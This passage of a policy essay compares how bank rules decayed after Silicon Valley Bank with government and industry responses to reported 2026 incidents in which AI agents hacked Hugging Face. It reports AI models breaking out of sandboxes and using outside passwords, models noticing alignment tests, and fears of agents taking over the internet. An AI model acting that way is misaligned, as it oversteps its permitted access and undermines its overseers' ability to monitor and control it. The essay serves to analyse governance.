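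Regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal in March 2026 and put forward a new framework, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) reports that large banks were still lobbying over the details in June. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Fed would finish the rules soon but gave no new figure for their effect on capital, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. By then, three years and nine months after SVB failed, the main capital rules proposed in response were still not in force.

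The Fed has meanwhile relaxed other rules. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years and to ask for public comment on the tests' scenarios every year (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). In October it announced plans to raise the bank size at which tougher standards apply (Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Bowman has also cut the supervision division by about 30%. But in one step toward stricter supervision, examiners must now send their leaders a monthly list of problems they were unsure whether to act on.

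Bowman argues that unchanged thresholds burden small banks that have become no riskier, and that supervisors should concentrate on serious financial risks. SVB's 54 findings support her second point. Much of Dodd-Frank remains in force. The largest banks still face stress tests and extra capital requirements, and most standard derivatives go through clearing houses. The rules have weakened most for medium-sized banks, whose failure seemed less frightening.

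### Why rules decay

Chatham House points out that the opportunity a crisis creates can be lost when attention shifts and established interests regroup. In public health, the same loss of attention produces the cycle of panic and neglect. A bank pays for a capital rule every year and can employ people to argue against it, while the benefit is spread thinly over millions of people who will never know which crisis the rule prevented.

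Success makes the rule harder to defend. Suppose its supporters believe it has cut the annual chance of a crisis from 4% to 1%, while its critics believe the chance was always 1%. Both sides expect a 90% chance of ten quiet years while the rule is in force (0.99¹⁰), so a quiet decade is no evidence for either side. If politicians then repeal the rule and its supporters were right, the next ten years still have a 66% chance of being quiet (0.96¹⁰). Most of those politicians would have left office before anyone had reason to blame them.

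Voters give politicians little reason to resist. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how each county's vote changed between presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. It gained no detectable votes from preparedness spending, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

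Relief doesn't reach counties at random, and a president who sends money may also visit and appear on local television, so the money may not explain all the gain. The $15 figure depends on projecting savings far into the future. Preparedness programmes were small, and many voters had probably never heard of them. A limit on AI after a failed power grab would be much better known, so voters might treat it differently, at least while they remembered why it existed.

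### What helps a rule to last

Trading halts have the advantage of being visible. When the market stopped four times in March 2020, investors were reminded why the rule existed. A capital requirement gives no such reminder, because nothing visible happens when it prevents a bank run. Regular public tests could partly make up for this. If inspectors of AI developers published how often their tests had caught a model trying to evade its limits, people would keep seeing why the rules were needed, even though no attempt had succeeded.

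Rules also last when somebody gains from keeping them. The United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933, over the objections of the main bankers' association. Depositors came to rely on it, and small banks found it helped them compete with large ones. Congress has since raised the limit from $2,500 to $250,000. Similarly, clearing houses earn fees from the derivatives that Dodd-Frank requires traders to clear through them. Chatham House argues that lasting reform needs people who will build such coalitions before the pressure for change disappears. Limits on AI might gain defenders among auditors and security firms. But because their income would depend on inspections, these firms could be just as content with a rule that required a lot of paperwork and little restraint.

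How a rule adjusts also matters. The banks' complaint about the $50 billion threshold was partly fair, and Congress responded by raising it fivefold. If Dodd-Frank had raised the threshold automatically as the economy grew, the banks would have lost their best argument. The Fed is now considering adjusting its thresholds every five years. Thresholds in AI laws become outdated faster. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that amount of computing becomes cheaper every year. More developers will cross the threshold, and some will have good reason to ask for a higher one. A formula for moving it would have to account for what models can do as well as what computing costs, since a cheap model may be as dangerous as an expensive one was a few years earlier.

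These features are easiest to build into rules that restrict companies only slightly. An AI version of a trading halt might stop all of a company's agents for an hour whenever one of them left its permitted network. Developers could probably accept that if their rivals had to do the same, and everyone would see it work. They would also remain free to build more capable agents. A limit on agents' capabilities would cost a few rich companies money every day, and the longer it worked, the less evidence there would be that it was needed.

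## What governments and companies did after the AI break-ins of 2026

The break-ins are the closest we have yet come to a test of the hopeful argument, though they were not a power grab. By early December 2026, less than five months after Hugging Face made the attack public, AI companies had promised to let outsiders watch them work and had signed an accord at the White House. California and a group of nonprofits had gone to court, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But there was still no new federal law, and no agreement stopped any company from building a more capable model.

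### Plans from before the attack

The US government first continued with a plan it already had. In June, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their most capable models for government review up to 30 days before release (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The order also told the Treasury and two security agencies to work with industry on finding and fixing software flaws (CGTN, 2026). On 3 and 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the attack, White House officials discussed the testing scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The scheme was a form of preparedness because it could give the government early notice of what a model could do, but it was voluntary and put no limits on what companies could train.

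The House of Representatives also had a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it on 27 July as potentially the country's first comprehensive system for overseeing the most capable models. That was six days after OpenAI's admission, so the bill's drafters had almost certainly started work before they knew about the attack.

In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because it was worried about what the model could do in cybersecurity. It made this decision without a law requiring it or a promise from its rivals to do the same.

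### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Public debate grew much more intense in the second week of September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the danger AI posed to humanity. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The essay gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thought that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and he worried that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers.

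Amodei had earlier wanted better evidence of danger before supporting much stronger action, and he now cited a near miss as part of that evidence. He warned readers not to dismiss the attack because nobody had been hurt, or to treat it as one company's failure. Every leading developer, he wrote, should act as if it had happened to them. The near miss had served as a warning shot for at least one powerful person, as expected under the hopeful argument.

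His plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and said it would not wait for others.

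Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models rather than pause, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

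The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. But such supervision can fail, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors knew about the bank's weaknesses and did too little. The evaluators would also lack the legal power that bank supervisors have. METR has already admitted that wanting to be invited back influenced some of its decisions about what to publish.

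The second step has a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. That is true of anything OpenAI does alone, but a joint limit on speed would probably need one or the other.

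Altman agreed within hours that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Berkowitz also quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought the essay was really an argument for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

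Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but thinks this is a reason for governments rather than companies to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and was about to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to fear from a slowdown than the companies behind it, so its support for one is weaker evidence of alarm than the same support from a company that was behind.

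### Did development slow down?

Anthropic kept its promise to work with embedded evaluators, the one promise it could keep on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that the company had begun this work.

Companies kept releasing new models and products, however. On 29 September OpenAI presented a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Halfway through Altman's speech, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI had slowed Astra in August, but this does not seem to have held the model back for long, because an updated version,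 GPT-6.2 Astra, was setting records in November.

One of those records was on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, confirmed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. The result gives no sign that development had slowed, though a single test is a poor measure of overall progress.

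It doesn't prove that the companies broke their word, either. Perhaps Anthropic would have released its November models in October if the break-ins had never happened. Amodei had also written that after a slowdown, "Progress will still seem fast". That makes the promise nearly impossible to check from outside, since a company would keep releasing better models whether or not it had slowed down. The embedded evaluators might be able to check it if they knew the company's original plans and could publish their findings.

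OpenAI put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", a delay that could ease the pressure to hurry. Meanwhile, it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on 19 November, after warning investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

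The clearest technical improvement was that Anthropic's models became less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off space for running software. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5, the model that took unauthorised actions during the British government's test in the summer, used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor.

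That is a large drop, but the new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The new model may respect limits more, or part of the drop may come from it being better at noticing tests. Either way, the improvement is a patch, and the company can go on to build a more capable model.

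In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts the strategy behind all of this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a careful company leading the race can raise its rivals' standards to its own, though he admits that leading also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify that speedup.

### Stalled bills in Congress

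Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to disclose more, report incidents and submit to outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

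Some of the Senate's ideas were much stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and let the government block a model it considered unsafe. Anthropic's policy chief had asked for such a power on the day of Amodei's essay. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

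Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wanted to ban superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own safety bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As of 15 September, none of these bills had a timetable (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

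John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, then tried to rush through his own bill, which would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism. The Senate blocked the attempt within days, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax office.

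The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, so a single senator can stop one that most of the others support. These failures are therefore weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone, but they suggest that the scare had not made objecting to a safety bill politically dangerous, at least for Republicans.

The most promising talks were between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could not take up a bill until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. In Kingdon's terms, the Senate had a problem that worried both parties and more proposals than it could use, but the politics stream did not yet favor a bill.

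In November Amodei was still suggesting what a federal law should contain. His outline covered risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some way of pacing development overall. He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws, which conflicted with his position on states, so even supporters of a strict law had an important issue to disagree about.

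### The White House Accord

On 29 September, while Congress waited, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which didn't need a vote in Congress. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed each should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should check again. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly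 to develop common standards, though they did not say how often.

One clause clearly comes from the break-ins. It asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

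AI companies had made similar promises before. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 of them, and Apple joined a year later (White House, 2024). Those commitments included outside testing of models before release. Biden then issued an order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office. The 2026 accord covers more of what happens inside a company, including the training of unreleased models, where the trouble had started, but a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

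The government has at least set deadlines for the companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

The accord brought rivals together, since all six companies are competitors or suppliers of competitors. But they agreed only to supervision, and a company that follows every clause can still build as fast as it likes. INPO, the electricity companies' own inspection body, worked partly because companies were embarrassed to get bad results from their peers. An auditor who is hired by the company and reports to its board might not have the same effect.

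### Courts and the European Commission

Lawsuits were another way to seek stronger action. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If the state wins, OpenAI will be held liable for its own conduct, but the case would not directly bind other developers.

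Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). It is the only one of these responses that seeks a binding halt at several leading companies at once. Courts seldom stop a whole industry under a consumer protection law, so the suit probably has little chance of success, and a ruling could not bind developers in China.

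The nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. This gives executives a new reason to be careful about what they say in public, since a frank essay about the dangers of AI could be used as evidence against its author. As a result, the next company to have a near miss may not share its concerns publicly.

The European Union had an advantage over the United States because it had passed its AI law before the scare. Since 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's admission, the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg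 reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission may find that the law doesn't cover the break-ins. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests on unreleased models, which are the tests that went wrong. Even a successful case would most likely end in a fine and better containment. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, which could restrain a developer more, but it had not done this to either company by early December.

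### Washington and Beijing

Coordinated restraint would need China's cooperation, but the American and Chinese governments each doubted that the other wanted restraint. A week before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

Amodei had suggested several levels of agreement between them. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A promise to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other. Self-improvement is much harder to monitor than missiles, however, because it happens out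 of sight inside a data centre.

On 24 September, before the meeting had properly begun, Trump ruled out a slowdown. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) instead contrasts his position with Xi's. Two days later, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to what he calls the hoax of global warming. He added that he would rather not work with China on AI because the United States was well ahead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

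On 29 September Trump gave two more reasons not to work with Xi. He said it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He also said joint action could leak American secrets to China, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), a Chinese news report that treats the claim as a smear.

The worry about secrets is serious, and Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in arms control. The rest of Trump's case depends on whether the danger is real. In the earlier scoring example, holding back made sense only for a government that feared the results of racing. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax doesn't fear those results, so he will prefer to race no matter what China does.

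China's foreign ministry gave a more welcoming but general answer. It said that the world needed a broad framework that included every country, that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone. This position differed from Amodei's plan, which began with American companies, then brought in democracies, and left China until last. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing could reasonably see a slowdown on those terms as a way to preserve America's lead.

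Still, the two governments agreed at the September meeting to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement came nine weeks after OpenAI's admission, whereas Washington and Moscow took almost eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis to agree on their hotline. Like the hotline, the channel is meant to help governments respond to a crisis. It may be valuable if an AI system ever escapes into another country's networks, but it doesn't oblige either government to prevent an escape.

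Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China said AI should always remain under human control. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side included that promise in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In two months, Trump had gone from refusing guardrails to recommending them. That change matters if negotiators can turn it into a written agreement, but they had not published one by early December.

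### How much was due to the break-ins?

The timing suggests that the break-ins alone were not enough to start the September debate. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, but the surge of outrage in Congress came about seven weeks later. Berkowitz credits the Anthropic researcher's resignation with bringing the argument about AI safety to the public. METR's detailed account of the attack had appeared only two weeks before the resignation, and Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident in the same week, so their effects are hard to separate. The resignation gave journalists a person to interview and a warning anyone could understand. Without the break-ins as evidence, though, readers might have taken the warning as one more prediction of doom.

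Amodei also gave more than one reason for wanting a slower pace. He listed recursive self-improvement ahead of the attack, and he might have called for a slowdown by the end of the year even if OpenAI's agents had not carried it out. By June he had already published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he complained that governments moved far too slowly for a technology like this.

The elections on 3 November both encouraged and delayed legislation. They gave members of Congress a reason to look active, and some introduced bills. But a full agreement between the parties was harder to reach during a campaign, and Cruz put off his committee's work until after the vote. Companies' commercial motives are also hard to judge. A company preparing to sell shares might want to appear responsible, or it might want rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. It would also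 have good reason not to tell investors that its products were about to improve more slowly, yet Amodei told them this two months before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

The wording of each response is better evidence of its cause. The White House accord's clause on hacking, California's lawsuit and the Commission's questions about containment deal directly with what the agents did, so they would probably not exist without the break-ins. Calls to slow down AI as a whole have several possible causes.

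Public support for slowing AI development seems to have been widespread long before the break-ins, though it had produced little federal legislation. In 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred slower development. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether support for a slowdown rose or fell after July.

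Voters also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to rogue agents. A poll by *The New York Times* and Siena University in September found that 61% of likely voters opposed building data centres for AI. People living near a proposed data centre often worry about their electricity bills and water supply, so a politician could be wrong to read the 61% as support for safety rules.

### A quick response without penalties

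The responses look like this on the ranking from no change to coordinated restraint:

| Response | Place on the ranking in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's better-behaved models | Patch |
| OpenAI's slowing of Astra | Restraint by one actor, apparently brief |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Preparedness, with some chance of supporting restraint later |
| White House accord | Preparedness, without penalties |
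| Bills in Congress | No change yet |
| Lawsuits by California and the nonprofits | No change unless a court orders one |
| European Commission's inquiries | No change yet |
| US–China incident channel | Preparedness |
| Trump and Xi's talk of "joint guardrails" | No change yet |

Audits and evaluators don't fit the ranking perfectly. They don't limit development, but their findings could persuade a company to hold a model back, and no one can enforce a limit without a way to check whether companies obey it. They could generously be called a first step toward restraint, but years can pass without further steps, as happened after Biden's voluntary commitments.

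The response was quick by the standards of earlier near misses. Trump and the companies signed their accord 70 days after OpenAI's admission. After Three Mile Island, Kemeny's commission took about seven months to report, and the electricity companies founded INPO about two months later. The AI break-ins had killed no one and done little financial damage, yet within those 70 days the heads of rival companies had publicly agreed that their industry was moving too fast.

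A sceptic would answer that governments and companies could act quickly because nobody had to give anything up. The companies can break every promise they made without being fined, and the president who witnessed the most important of them thinks the underlying fear is a hoax. The proposals that stalled were the strict ones, such as a power to block unsafe models. The sceptic has the stronger argument about restraint, but the promises still have some value because reporters, courts and Congress can hold the companies to published commitments and deadlines.

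The break-ins were also less alarming than a failed power grab would be. If an AI system had clearly tried to take lasting control, Trump might have found it much harder to use the word "hoax", and objecting to Warner's bill might have been politically riskier. Such an attempt could equally have strengthened the case for building American defences faster.

Five months is too short to judge laws or lawsuits. On 5 December, the first deadlines under the accord were weeks away, neither lawsuit was a month old, and Congress had just returned to the subject after an election. By comparison, the right-to-know rules became law 14 months after the leak at Institute.
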